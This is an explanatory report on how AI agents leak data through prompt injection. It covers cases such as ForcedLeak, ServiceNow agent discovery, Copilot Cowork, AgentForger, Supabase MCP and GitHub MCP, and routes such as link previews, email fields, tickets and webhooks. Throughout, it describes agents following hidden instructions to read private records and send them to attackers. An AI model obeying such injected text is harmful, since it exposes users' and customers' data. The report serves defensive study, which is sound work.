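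Noma Security reported the flaw on 28 July 2025, and Salesforce deployed patches by 8 September, according to TechNadu's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data*. Ravia told The Hacker News (2025) that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak. Both attacks used an image to get past a browser policy. But EchoLeak depended on a Microsoft service that forwarded the data, while in ForcedLeak, Noma Security owned the permitted domain and received the data directly. Salesforce could have prevented ForcedLeak by tracking who owned the domains it permitted, but this would not have stopped EchoLeak.

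Salesforce later added Trusted URLs, a control that changes the agent's answer before the browser displays it. PromptArmor's *One key way Salesforce mitigates AI risk* explains that the software puts a fixed placeholder in place of every address that an administrator hasn't approved. This covers links, images, embedded pages and backgrounds. The browser never receives the unapproved addresses, so it can't request them and the user can't click them.

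The control applies to answers in Agentforce's chat inside the Salesforce web app. It doesn't cover the agent's use of tools, for which PromptArmor recommends other defences, such as human approval. PromptArmor also advises administrators not to approve whole groups of addresses on sites where strangers can publish content, and not to let approved sites supply images unless the company needs them.

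A separate Salesforce setting can mask names, email addresses and other sensitive details before the text reaches the model. The model can't leak a detail it never receives, whether through a URL or through a route nobody has found yet. However, an agent can't use a masked customer name when its task requires the real one.

In September 2026, Zenity Labs published SalesBleed, an attack that got past Trusted URLs. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it again used Web-to-Lead. A hostile entry stayed in the customer records until an Agentforce agent processed it during normal work. The agent then looked up company names and deal sizes, and the data left through DNS, evading the redaction. No employee had to click anything, and the attacker needed no Salesforce account.

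Redaction can prevent a DNS leak only if it removes the hostname before any program looks it up. Infosecurity Magazine does not explain how the hostname got past Salesforce's filter.

Zenity Labs reported SalesBleed in June, and Salesforce fully fixed the bypass on 18 August. The article describes what attackers could have done and does not report a known theft. According to Zenity Labs, attackers could have used the injected text to request anything that the agent's record-search tool could reach, including contacts and accounts. Closing the DNS route does not reduce that access, and strangers can still submit text through the Web-to-Lead form, which has to stay open to collect enquiries.

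### Link previews

Slack and Discord show a page's title and picture beneath a link, a preview they call unfurling. To make the preview, they request the page, so its server receives any private data in the link even if nobody clicks.

Suppose the shop's agent posts a summary of each ticket in a staff-only Slack channel. The customer who filed the ticket can't read the channel. But if the ticket has led the agent to include a link to the customer's server, Slack's preview request will send that server whatever data the agent put in the address. Deleting the message a minute later won't stop the leak, because Slack has already sent the request.

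In Slack and Telegram, the chat company's own preview software typically makes the request. The request therefore bypasses the employee's browser, where a Content Security Policy could apply, and the shop's network, where a firewall could block it. The shop may also be unable to see the request at all, as Radware's researchers found with ShadowLeak.

The sender can turn link previews off in some apps. Willison (2024), in *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, passes on Johann Rehberger's advice that developers whose software posts to Slack can set `unfurl_links` and `unfurl_media` to false when they send a message. These settings belong in the code that posts the message, where injected text can't change them. If the model fills them in as tool parameters, an attacker may be able to get it to turn previews back on.

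PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* found that OpenClaw, an agent that people can message through chat apps, was exposed to data leaks through link previews in its default Telegram configuration. Adding `linkPreview: false` to its Telegram settings stopped the preview requests in the researchers' test. The default matters because many users won't know that this setting exists.

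PromptArmor also set up a public website where people can test their own combination of agent and chat app. The site records whether a preview request arrives, which company's software made it and what data the address contained. Visitors can then report which agent posted the link, and the site uses these reports to show which combinations appear riskiest. They can also report combinations that produced no preview.

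Such reports can show that a particular combination of agent and chat app leaks data, but they don't give a reliable ranking. People choose what to test, so a popular agent may get more reports than a less safe one. Two users of the same agent and app can also get different results if one has changed the preview setting. A company should therefore test its own installation, and test again after changing the agent or the chat app.

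Turning previews off leaves the link in the message, where a colleague may still click it. The agent's harmless links also lose their previews. PromptArmor would like chat companies to offer the setting for individual chats and channels, so that a company could turn previews off only where its agents post.

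## What can leave through email the agent sends?

An agent with no images or link previews in its output can still send data to outsiders by email. The shop's support agent writes to customers, couriers and suppliers, so the shop can't block all outside recipients. The data that leaves in a message and the people who receive it depend on which fields the agent can fill in.

### The fields of a message

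A mail tool typically has parameters for the recipients, subject, body and attachments. Some fields carry data, and others determine who gets it:

| Field | What it can disclose | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| To and Cc | The whole message, and the other recipients' addresses | Everyone listed |
| Bcc (blind copy) | The whole message | The hidden recipient, without the others knowing |
| Reply-To | Later answers, which often quote the original message | Whoever owns the reply address |
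| Subject | A short text, such as a name or login code | Recipients, and often anyone with access to mail server logs |
| Body | Text, earlier messages quoted below it, and the addresses of images | Recipients, and the operators of the image servers |
| Attachments | Whole files, including comments and hidden columns | Recipients |
| Links to shared files | The file, and often later versions of it | Anyone who has the link, if the sharing settings allow it |

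A mail program gives the server a list of delivery addresses, called the envelope, separately from the headers that readers see. A Bcc address is in the envelope but normally not in the delivered headers, so a customer can't tell that a stranger received the same reply. The stranger's address can still appear in the sending server's log.

An email address can also carry data. Many mail services ignore any text between a plus sign and the @, so a message to `zoe+48213@mail.example` reaches `zoe@mail.example` with the order number, 48213, still in the address. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026), a write-up for the bug bounty company Intigriti, describes this method working against the AI assistant built into Google's Chrome browser. When a user asked the assistant to draft a reply, hidden text in the original email made it put the conversation's case number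 into a reply address belonging to the attacker. A filter that checked only the subject and body would have missed the case number. Chrome's vulnerability programme marked the report "Won't Fix".

### Replies, forwarding and mailing lists

A reply usually quotes the earlier messages in the thread. Suppose a colleague forwards Zoë Hart's complaint to a supplier, they discuss whether she is lying, and the agent then answers her from the same thread. The agent may write one polite sentence, but the quoted text below it shows her the whole discussion.

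When an attacker starts the conversation, the agent already has an address to reply to, so the attacker doesn't need to hide one in the message. A Cloud Security Alliance article describes how researchers got a customer service agent to email them the names of its knowledge sources, then used it to extract entire customer records.

An agent that sets up automatic forwarding can disclose many later messages with one action. Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office work, can create mail rules in Outlook, but it first shows the user exactly what a rule will do and asks for approval. That approval matters more than approval for a single email, because the mail server applies a forwarding rule to every matching message that arrives later. Switching off the agent wouldn't remove the rule. Recipients can have forwarding rules too, so a message to a colleague may end up in that colleague's personal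 account.

A distribution list hides its recipients behind one address. If `returns-team@shop.example` includes an outside contractor, the agent and anyone checking its draft see only an internal address. A sample prompt from Microsoft tells Copilot Cowork not to include external attendees on an email. That instruction works only if the model follows it, and even then the model can't exclude a contractor if it sees only the list's address. A mail server can check the individual recipients after expanding the list.

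### How a ticket reached agents with more power

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to handle support tickets and internal requests. Its Now Assist agents can pass work to one another through a feature called agent discovery. In 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni showed that someone could use a ticket's text to exploit this feature and reach tools that the agent reading the ticket didn't have.

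The default settings meet all three conditions for agents to discover each other: the language model supports discovery, the agents belong to the same team, and each agent is discoverable. Agents that a company deploys to the same chat channel join one team automatically. When an agent can't finish a task alone, background software looks for another agent on the team that can.

In Costello's main test, one agent categorised tickets and another could read and change records. An ordinary user, who could create tickets but not read other people's, wrote instructions for the agent in a new ticket's description. The instructions were to copy the contents of someone else's ticket into the new one, and to find other agents if it needed help. When an administrator had the first agent process the new ticket, the second agent copied the text into it, where the user could read it. ServiceNow's protection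 against prompt injection was on throughout.

The agents normally run with the permissions of whoever starts the task, here the administrator. Under the rule that David C relays, their permissions would have dropped to those of the ticket's author, and the copy would have failed.

Costello also got data out by email on a system that was set up to send email. AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* describes a test in which a ticket asked for information from another person's ticket to be sent by email. The agent that read the request called on other agents with the necessary access, such as one that could send email. A leak by email is harder to undo than one in a ticket, because an administrator can delete text from a ticket but can't reliably recall an email from an outsider's inbox.

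ServiceNow told Costello that the system was working as designed. It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risks of communication between agents, but in early 2026 the feature was still on by default, according to AdExchanger. Costello told The Hacker News that he too considers this "expected behavior" rather than a bug in the AI, but he wants companies to have to opt in. The AI Agent Index, hosted at MIT, classes his finding as risk research rather than an incident.

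Opting in seems the better default, because an administrator who adds a mail agent to a channel has little reason to suspect that the ticket-sorting agent can now, in effect, send email.

AppOmni, which sells software for monitoring such agents, recommends supervising tools that send mail or change records. It also recommends giving each team only the agents needed for one task. Separate teams limit what a hostile ticket can reach, but a team that answers customers by email still needs access to records and a way to send mail.

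### Why the user's own inbox isn't a safe destination

A company might let an agent send email without approval only to the person using it. Copilot Cowork effectively worked this way. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, published in May 2026, found that the agent's emails and Teams messages to the user went out immediately, and users had no setting to change this. Microsoft, however, claims that the agent never takes sensitive actions, such as sending an email, without the user's explicit consent.

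The researchers' demonstration used a Teams message:

1. The user uploads a skill, a file of reusable instructions, without noticing that five of its 81 lines come from an attacker.
2. The user asks for a review of the week's work, and the agent loads the skill.
3. The agent obtains download links for the user's files. The links are pre-authenticated, so anyone who opens one can download the file.
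4. The agent sends the user a message containing images, with the download links inside the images' addresses.
5. The user opens the message, Teams requests the images, and the attacker's server receives the links.

Opening a message in Outlook can trigger the same kind of request. The user was entitled to everything in the message, but the image server's operator was also an observer, though not listed in any recipient field.

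A pre-authenticated link works much like one of Hardy's capabilities, since anyone who has the link can use it to gain access. One short link can disclose a spreadsheet of any size, so the length limit on URLs hardly matters.

The attack worked in all five of PromptArmor's trials, though five is too few to give a reliable success rate. It also worked when the researchers selected Claude Opus 4.7, a recent model, instead of letting Microsoft choose between it and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and Opus 4.7 found more files to leak. The user couldn't see the message's contents in Copilot Cowork's record of the task.

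PromptArmor describes the problem as a design risk and mentions no fix. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork*, updated in August 2026, says approval is required for "actions involving other people, such as sending emails or messages". That wording doesn't clearly cover a message to oneself.

Administrators can block file downloads from selected SharePoint sites. Copilot can then still use the files' contents but can't retrieve a download link, according to PromptArmor's *Securing Microsoft Copilot Cowork* (2026). The setting also seriously restricts employees, who can no longer download or print those files or open them in the Word and Excel apps. It wouldn't stop an agent from copying a few sentences from a file into an image address. Stopping the mail program from loading outside images would prevent both download links and copied text from leaking through image addresses.

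### Email as a way to send orders and collect results

An agent that reads and sends email can take instructions from an outsider and email back the results. Zenity Labs demonstrated this in AgentForger, an attack on OpenAI's Workspace Agents, which companies can connect to their apps and run on a schedule.

An employee clicked a link to ChatGPT's real website, and the page automatically ran a prompt contained in the link. The prompt built a new agent with the attacker's instructions and the employee's access, so the attacker didn't have to hijack an existing one. It also changed the approval setting for Outlook from "Always ask" to "Never ask". For the attack to work, the employee had to be logged in, be able to use Workspace Agents and have already connected at least one app.

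The new agent checked the employee's mailbox every five minutes for messages from the attacker. It carried out the task in each one and emailed back the results, with no further clicks from the employee.

In the tests, Zenity Labs received a map of the organisation's people and projects, then details of a board presentation about missed revenue and planned job cuts. The agent also found an employee list with pay data. The researchers also asked it to look for passwords in Slack as an exercise in preventing data leaks. It found a database username and password and emailed both to them, according to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*.

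Blocking email to outside addresses would have kept these results from reaching the attacker, but the attacker could still have sent the agent orders. In another test, the agent used the employee's Teams account to send colleagues a link to a fake Microsoft login page. Any password a colleague typed there would have gone to the attacker without passing through the agent's email. A company therefore also has to consider whose incoming messages an agent treats as tasks. An internal assistant can ignore orders from strangers, but a support agent has to act on at least some of their requests.

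Zenity Labs reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June by removing the URL parameter that carried the prompt, The Decoder reports. Zenity disclosed the flaw publicly on 23 July in *One Click, One Attacker-Controlled Agentic Insider* (2026). The fix prevents a link from building an agent this way, but it doesn't change what an agent can do with a mailbox once someone has given it permission to read and send mail.

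### A mail tool that added its own recipient

Even if the model fills in every field correctly, the tool can change the message before sending it. This happened with `postmark-mcp`, an MCP server that sends mail through the email delivery service Postmark. Unlike the researchers' demonstrations, it was malicious software that someone released for real use.

The security company Koi found that a developer had copied Postmark's code and published it under the same name on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. The first 15 versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address Koi linked to the developer. Postmark confirmed that the package secretly copied emails and said it had no involvement with the package.

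The model never filled in the Bcc field, so it had nothing suspicious to refuse. An approval screen that showed only the model's parameters would also have looked normal. Someone could have caught the extra recipient only by inspecting the package's code or comparing the addresses the model chose with those in the mail server's log.

The number of victims is unknown. Koi counted 1,500 downloads a week and assumed a fifth were in active use, which gave it about 300 organisations. It then guessed each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, for a total of 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* puts all downloads before the package's removal at just over 1,643. The weekly figure therefore can't have lasted long, and one organisation may account for several downloads. Koi's estimate gives little idea of how much mail the developer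 received.

The malicious version appeared on 17 September 2025, according to ThaiCERT. The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but copies that people had already installed remained. Postmark advised users to uninstall it, check their mail logs and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email. A company can reduce the risk by fixing the version of each mail tool it uses and reviewing updates before installing them. These precautions would have kept out version 1.0.16 only if the reviewer had noticed the added line.

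### Messages that an outsider helps to write

Support chatbots often offer to email visitors a transcript of their chat. The visitor wrote part of the transcript and can steer what the chatbot writes in the rest, but the email comes from the company's address. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe one chatbot that also accepted messages by email and trusted the sender's name in the From header. An attacker could pose as a victim and make the chatbot send that victim a phishing message from the real support address.

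This alone doesn't leak private data, because the attacker influences the message but only the victim receives it. The researchers found that some chatbots also copied their reply to anyone listed in the Cc field of the incoming email. An attacker could pose as a customer, ask for billing details and receive a copy of the answer.

Checking whether the sender is genuine doesn't always help. In one version of the attack, the email contains two From addresses and a separate Sender address, and the system treats a different one as the customer's at each step. The mail system checks the attacker's From address, which is genuine, and accepts the message. The agent then looks up the account belonging to the victim's From address and replies to the attacker's Sender address.

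An attacker can use a customer's automatic out-of-office reply to send instructions to the agent. The attacker emails the customer while posing as the company's support address, with an order to the agent in the subject line. The customer's mail program automatically replies to the real support address and repeats the subject, so the agent receives an authentic email from the customer containing the attacker's order. The agent's answer goes to the customer, so the attacker learns nothing directly, but the agent may already have changed the account or sent money.

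De Ceukelaire's research earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties over a few weekends. The write-up doesn't name most of the affected companies, so their customers can't tell which of them have fixed the flaws.

A support system can avoid the copied replies by sending account information only to the address already on the customer's record and ignoring any reply or copy addresses in the incoming message. This works only if a stranger can't change the record. The Jerusalem Post reported that Zenity's researchers also demonstrated an attack on Salesforce Einstein in which fake service requests redirected customer communications to addresses the researchers controlled.

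## When can an outsider read what the agent writes in tickets and shared records?

In Costello's main ServiceNow test, one agent copied another person's ticket into a ticket the attacker had filed, and the attacker read it there. Tickets suit this kind of theft because the submitter can both give the agent text to read and see what it writes in the ticket.

When the shop's agent answers Zoë Hart, it saves a comment in the shop's own help desk, and she reads it on the ticket's page, as intended. The agent never contacts an unfamiliar server, so a list of permitted web addresses wouldn't block the comment, even if it contained another customer's order.

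### How a database's private table reached a customer

Supabase hosts databases for people who build apps. Its databases support row-level security, a set of rules that decide which rows of a table each user may read or change. A rule for the shop's ticket messages might look like this:

```sql
create policy "Customers read their own messages"
on support_messages for select
using (customer_id = auth.uid());
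```

Here `auth.uid()` is the identity of the logged-in user. The database returns a message only if the customer number stored with it matches that identity.

In July 2025, the security company General Analysis demonstrated how an agent could get data past such rules. The agent was the one in Cursor, the code editor, connected to a test database through Supabase's MCP server. Pomerium's *When AI Has Root* sets out the three roles involved:

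| Who | Database role | What the role permits |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | `anon` | Filing a ticket and adding messages to it |
| Support worker | A limited support role | Reading and answering tickets, but not opening sensitive tables |
| Developer's agent | `service_role` | Running any command on any table, regardless of row-level security |

The data reached the customer in five steps:

1. The customer filed a ticket whose text contained instructions for the developer's agent.
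2. The developer asked the agent to show the latest open ticket, and the agent read the customer's message.
3. The agent read every row of `integration_tokens`, a private table of secret tokens.
4. It added the contents to `support_messages` as a new message in the customer's ticket.
5. The customer refreshed the page and saw the tokens.

The agent's key bypassed row-level security in steps 3 and 4. The rules applied in step 5, but they let the customer read the message because it belonged to the customer's own ticket. Such rules check which row someone wants to read and don't check where its contents came from.

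A support worker's role had no access to the token table. If the agent had used that role to read the ticket, step 3 would have failed, and the developer would still have seen the ticket.

### Supabase's reply and read-only mode

Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (September 2025) responded that nobody had reported a customer losing data this way. It also objected that MCP does not bypass row-level security, but conceded that the server may run with higher privileges, as it did in the demonstration. In either case, a developer's tokens would be exposed once they were in an outsider's ticket.

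Supabase had tried wrapping query results in warnings telling the model not to follow commands inside them. It tested the warnings on weaker models, which are easier to fool, and experimented with classifiers that look for dangerous content. These measures reduced the risk but did not remove it. The company now advises developers never to connect an agent directly to production data (the live records of real customers) and to use a development copy or anonymised data instead.

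This is good advice for a developer building an app, which is what Supabase made the server for. But Supabase admits that many people who build alone with AI tools have no separate development database. The shop's support agent can't follow the advice because it has to look up real orders.

The company also recommends that users approve each tool call, but warns that they will tire of doing so. Approval was more likely to stop this leak than the one through encoded URLs in ShadowLeak, because a developer who has asked to see a ticket may well notice a query that names a table of tokens.

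Supabase's server also has a read-only mode. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, points out that this mode stops the agent from sending data to the attacker in this case, because the agent can no longer add a message to the ticket. In the current version, the database runs the agent's queries as a user without write permission, and Supabase disables the server's other tools for making changes, such as those that deploy code or copy the database. Archestra's *Connect Supabase to your AI assistants* reproduces instructions for an older version in which the setting covered only the two database tools, so a company that runs its own older copy should check what the setting does there.

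Read-only mode stops step 4 but not step 3. The agent can still read the tokens, and once they are in the model's input, it could send them out through a mail tool or a web request. Supabase therefore still ranks prompt injection as the main concern in this mode. The server can also be limited to one project, but that would not have helped, because the tickets and the tokens were in the same database.

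### A support engineer's permissions in Jira

The Supabase demonstration depended on an unusually powerful key, but a similar attack on Jira Service Management, Atlassian's help desk software, needed only a support engineer's ordinary permissions.

*PoC Attack Targeting Atlassian's Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Waizel, Attiya and Bamberger, 2025) describes a demonstration by the security company Cato Networks. An outsider submitted a ticket containing hidden instructions through the public portal. A support engineer then processed the ticket using Claude Sonnet, connected to Atlassian's MCP server. The agent followed the instructions, collected internal data that the engineer was entitled to see, and wrote it into the ticket. The outsider never had access to the MCP server.

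Giving the agent a less powerful key is harder in this case because the engineer needs to read internal records and answer customers, and an agent that helps with both needs the same permissions. Limiting the agent to the customer's permissions, as David C's rule requires, would cut it off from the internal records.

Cato Networks, which sells software for controlling AI tools, suggests a rule that blocks or flags any MCP call that creates, adds or edits something. Blocking these calls would have kept the data out of the ticket, but it would also stop the agent from posting replies. If the rule only flags the call, the customer may read the comment before anyone acts on the alert.

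Waizel and colleagues regard the problem as a pattern that affects many vendors and mention no fix from Atlassian. Atlassian warns its customers that AI models are "highly susceptible to unexpected instructions". In Zenity Labs' attack through a Jira ticket, the agent sent the secret out in a URL rather than writing it in a ticket or shared record.

### A pull request that nobody had to accept

A ticket in a help desk usually has a few readers. On GitHub, anyone can read what an agent posts in a public repository.

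Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes the GitHub case that Willison used as an example of the lethal trifecta. The researchers set up an account with a public repository, containing a Pacman game, and several private ones. They filed an issue on the game asking for more information about its author. When the account's owner asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the open issues, the agent read the private repositories and opened a pull request on the public one. The pull request included the name of a private project, the owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to South America.

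The agent had opened a pull request to add this information to the game's readme file. heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* notes that the information never reached the file, but everyone could see the pull request. Requiring a person to accept changes protects the code from bad edits but does not prevent this leak, because the pull request is public before anyone reviews it.

According to Invariant Labs, the server's code had no flaw, and GitHub could not fix the problem by changing the server alone. The company, which sells security tools for agents, recommends limiting an agent to one repository per session. Software outside the model blocks any tool call that names a different repository from the one in earlier calls. In the demonstration, this would have stopped the agent when it tried to open the first private repository.

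The rule is easy to enforce because it doesn't require anyone to judge whether a text is hostile. But it blocks harmless work, such as fixing a fault that affects two private projects. A narrower rule could block only writing to a public repository after reading a private one. The software would then need to check which repositories are currently public.

Claude Desktop, the program used in the demonstration, asks the user to confirm each tool call by default. Checking every call would prevent the leak, but the researchers suspect many users choose "always allow", according to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*.

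### A calendar event with other readers

Other people can open events in a calendar that its user may think of as private. The Hacker News reported in January 2026 that Liad Eliyahu of the security company Miggo used this against Google's assistant Gemini.

The attacker sent the target a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. Nothing happened until the target asked Gemini an ordinary question about the day's meetings. Gemini then read the invitation along with the other events and created a new event whose description summarized the target's private meetings. The target received a harmless answer in the chat.

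Miggo found that many companies' calendar settings would let the attacker see the new event. If a company hid employees' events from each other and from outsiders, the text would presumably have stayed private. Neither the user's question nor Gemini's answer gave any hint of these sharing settings, which determined whether the event leaked data. Miggo presented the flaw as a research finding rather than a theft, and Google has fixed it.

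In the Supabase and Jira demonstrations, the agent wrote the data into the attacker's own ticket. In this case, the hostile text arrived in one calendar event and the data left in another, so someone watching only the original invitation would have missed the leak.

### Command output on a public thread

The agents in these cases wrote to a shared record because injected text told them to. Some coding agents post on public threads as part of their normal work.

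Software companies can set a coding agent to start automatically when someone opens an issue or a pull request. The program around the model, often called a harness, decides which commands may run and what happens to the results. The harness may also have access to secrets, such as the key used to pay for the model or a token with write access to the repository.

Elad Meged of Novee Security tested this arrangement and disclosed his findings in late July 2026. Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* describes a pull request that arrived with a plausible bug report. The agent took some commands from it, the harness approved them because they looked safe, and the output went onto the thread by default. A command that displays a file counts as read-only because it changes nothing, but if the harness publishes the output, everyone who can read the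 thread can read the file.

Meged tested Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex in the vendors' own repositories, with their default configurations. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Meged found three successive flaws in Anthropic's setup, which kept disclosing secrets by new routes after the company patched the earlier ones. After Anthropic removed the agent's command-line access, he got secrets out through automatically approved read commands, and finally through public download counters on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models.

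A download counter is a shared record that an agent can change just by fetching a file. An outsider who knows which file stands for which letter can tell the letter from which counter rises. The agent doesn't have to post anything or contact the attacker's server.

The other two products had different flaws in how one stage of the software trusted another. In Gemini CLI, a command could read secrets that the harness had tried to remove from its environment. In Codex, an attacker could get the agent to write instructions into `AGENTS.md`, which a later stage with more privileges trusted.

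The vendors' repairs also differed, according to Witts and to Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*:

| Vendor | Repair |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Several patches, the registered flaw CVE-2026-54316, and new security features for Claude Code |
| Google | A new trust model for runs without a person present, after rating the flaw 10 out of 10 for severity |
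| OpenAI | Separate, isolated jobs in its own repository, and documentation that treats `AGENTS.md` as untrusted |

Witts reports that the vendors have patched all the flaws, while Underhill warns that companies with similar configurations may still be exposed. Both can be true, since OpenAI's repair to the workflow in its own repository, for example, doesn't fix similar workflows that other companies built. Neither account describes a theft by anyone other than the researcher.

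Meged advises companies to trace what happens to a command's output after approval. For an agent on a public repository, the simplest precaution is to keep the output in a log that only staff can open and let a person choose what to post. Contributors would then wait longer for an answer, which is a drawback for a project that adopted the agent to answer them quickly.

### Public replies and internal notes

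Help desks usually let staff add two kinds of comment to a ticket, a public reply for the customer and an internal note for colleagues. The difference can come down to a single value. When a program adds an internal note in Jira Service Management, it sends data in this form, according to Atlassian's *A Customer Notification was sent from an internal comment*:

```json
{
  "body": "Parcel found at the depot.",
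  "properties": [
    {"key": "sd.public.comment", "value": {"internal": true}}
  ]
}
```

Changing `true` to `false` shares the comment with the customer. As with Slack's preview settings, a developer can hard-code `true` in the tool so that the agent can write only internal notes.

Leaving the value out can have different results in different products. In Zendesk, another widely used help desk, later comments keep the setting chosen when the ticket was created unless a program changes it, according to Zendesk's *Ticket Comments*. If the ticket began as public and an agent leaves the value out, the agent's comment is public too. In an old bug report for the version of Jira's help desk that companies ran on their own servers, a user complained that comments from add-ons appeared as internal when the value was missing. An agent tested on one help desk may therefore publish its notes after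 a move to another.

Zendesk administrators can make staff comments private by default. According to Zendesk's *Changing the default privacy of ticket comments*, the setting covers comments made by email or in the web interface, but not live channels such as chat and social media. The same reply from the shop's agent might therefore be private if the complaint came by email but public if it came by chat.

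A public reply can also reach people other than the person who filed the ticket. In Zendesk, anyone copied on the ticket can read the reply. Syracuse University's *Orange Tracker Comments and Talking to Customers*, a guide to the university's Jira help desk, explains that a reply goes to the person who reported the problem and everyone listed as a request participant. If an agent can edit that list, a hostile ticket could make it add someone, who would then receive later replies, including those written by people.

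According to Zendesk's *Can customers see private notes*, customers cannot see internal notes. But an employee who answers tickets in Zendesk may also file one, for instance about a dispute with a manager. On the Enterprise plan, administrators can stop such employees from seeing internal notes on their own tickets. Without that restriction, an agent that puts the manager's confidential explanation in an internal note could disclose it to the employee who filed the ticket.

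### Fields, attachments and emails

Besides comments, a ticket has fields for details such as its status, priority or product, and administrators can usually choose which of them customers see. The security company Praetorian got an assistant to write its own hidden instructions, encoded in Base64, into the fields of a form. Praetorian warns in The Hacker News that any field, log or file an agent can write to may let data out, however well the chat is secured.

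Even a field with fixed choices can leak data. If a customer can see which of *n* values the agent picked, each update can carry up to log₂ *n* bits. A field with eight values can carry three bits per update, so two updates are enough to identify any letter of the alphabet. This is too slow to steal a customer list but fast enough to steal a short password, and a filter that looks for names or keys would find only valid field values.

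Attachments need a separate check. In Zendesk, a program uploads a file and then adds it to a comment, so an agent that adds it to a public comment instead of an internal note can expose a whole spreadsheet. Some systems also let anyone with the link open an attachment without logging in, even when the file belongs to an internal note.

Saving a comment often sends an email as well. In an example from Zendesk's *Ticket Audits*, one update adds a public comment, sends a notification and changes the ticket's status from "new" to "open". An agent may cause all of this with a single tool call. The same update can also trigger a webhook that passes the ticket's data to another company's system.

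Staff can change a public Zendesk comment to an internal one, but that doesn't recall the notification email. Jira also lets users change a comment's visibility after posting it. A comment that is internal now may therefore have been public when the notification went out, and checking only its current label would miss the leak.

### Old versions and later readers

Overwriting a secret may not remove it. Zendesk's audit record keeps the previous value of a changed field. That record is mainly for staff and their software, so outsiders can see the secret only if they can access the record. On GitHub, people who can read a comment can usually open its earlier versions too. If an agent posts a token in a public issue and then edits it out, the company should delete the old version and replace the token.

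A record can also gain readers long after the agent wrote it. Suppose the shop's agent writes notes in a private repository's issues and pull requests, including a customer's name from a bug report. If the shop later makes the repository public, those notes become public with the code. A help desk's solved tickets can also end up in a public help article. Staff therefore need to check the agent's old comments before they open a record to anyone else, because a check made when the agent writes covers only the people who can read the record at that time.

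## How do webhooks and permitted services carry data out?

When the shop's agent tags a ticket as "damaged", the help desk may automatically notify the courier through a webhook, an HTTP request that one system sends to a preset address whenever a certain event occurs. The request copies part of the ticket to the courier's server, even though the agent only edited the ticket.

### What a webhook sends

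An administrator sets up the webhook in advance by entering the courier's address, choosing the event and choosing which data to include. When the event occurs, the help desk fills in the data, called the payload, and sends something like this:

```
POST /hooks/claims HTTP/1.1
Host: parcels.example
Content-Type: application/json
X-Signature: sha256=5d1f...c09a

{"event": "ticket.updated", "order": "48213", "comment": "Box crushed on arrival."}
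```

The first two lines contain the preset address, and the last line is the payload. A POST request carries its data in a body, separate from the URL, so it can hold far more data than a URL can.

The signature is optional. To use one, the shop and the courier first agree on a secret key. The help desk then computes

s = HMAC-SHA256(k, m)

where k is the key, m is the body of the request and s is the signature. HMAC-SHA256 is a function that mixes a key and a message into a short code, which nobody can feasibly produce without the key. The courier repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key. If the results match, someone who holds the key sent the payload, and nobody changed it on the way.

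A signature protects the courier from forged messages, but it doesn't show that the courier should have the data. The help desk signs whatever the payload contains, including another customer's address if a hostile ticket has led the agent to write one there. The signature also doesn't encrypt the body, so whoever receives the request can read it without the key.

### Who controls the address and the payload

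A webhook tool is most dangerous when the model fills in the address. An attacker who steers the agent can then enter their own server's address and receive a whole document in one request. Some services also let programs create webhooks. An agent with that permission could register the attacker's address for every future ticket, and the help desk would keep sending data there even after the shop switched off the agent. A developer can prevent both by writing the address into the tool's code and giving the model no parameter for it.

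Even when a webhook's destination is fixed, the model may write the payload. Suppose a tool called `notify_courier` always contacts the courier but has a free-text field for delivery notes. A hostile ticket could lead the agent to put another customer's home address in that field. The courier would receive the address, and the ticket's author could read it if the courier's tracking page showed delivery notes. It's safer for the model to supply only an order number and for ordinary code to look up the few details the courier needs. That code should also check that the order belongs to the customer who filed the ticket, because the model could supply another customer's order number.

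An automation rule can send data even if the agent has no webhook tool at all. Help desks let administrators write rules that pair a condition with an action, which Zendesk calls triggers. The shop might have a rule like this:

```
When: a ticket has the tag "damaged" and someone adds a comment
Do:   send {{latest_comment}} to https://parcels.example/hooks/claims
```

The help desk replaces the placeholder in double braces with the comment's text. The agent only calls a tool that saves a comment, so the courier need not appear in the tool's description or on an approval screen. If the placeholder covers internal notes as well as public replies, the courier receives both. If the agent can add tags, a hostile ticket can get it to add one that activates the rule.

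Such a rule may be years older than the company's agent, dating from when only employees wrote the notes and they knew what the courier was supposed to see. Sending named fields, such as the order number and a damage category, is safer than sending the latest comment.

### A permitted domain with a stranger's account on it

A company could try to control all these requests with an allowlist of domains. This works if everyone who can read data on those domains is entitled to it. But many large services give an account to anyone who asks, and the same address can then deliver a file to the shop or to a stranger:

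```
POST https://api.storage.example/v1/files
Authorization: Bearer <the shop's key>

POST https://api.storage.example/v1/files
Authorization: Bearer <a stranger's key>
```

A filter that compares domains treats these requests as identical. A firewall can't tell them apart either unless it decrypts the traffic. Superhuman's leak through Google Forms had the same cause, but the form's address rather than a key determined who could read the data.

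The default list of allowed sites in Google's code editor Antigravity included `webhook.site`, which gives anyone an address and shows them every request sent to it. Google presumably allowed the site because developers use it to test webhooks.

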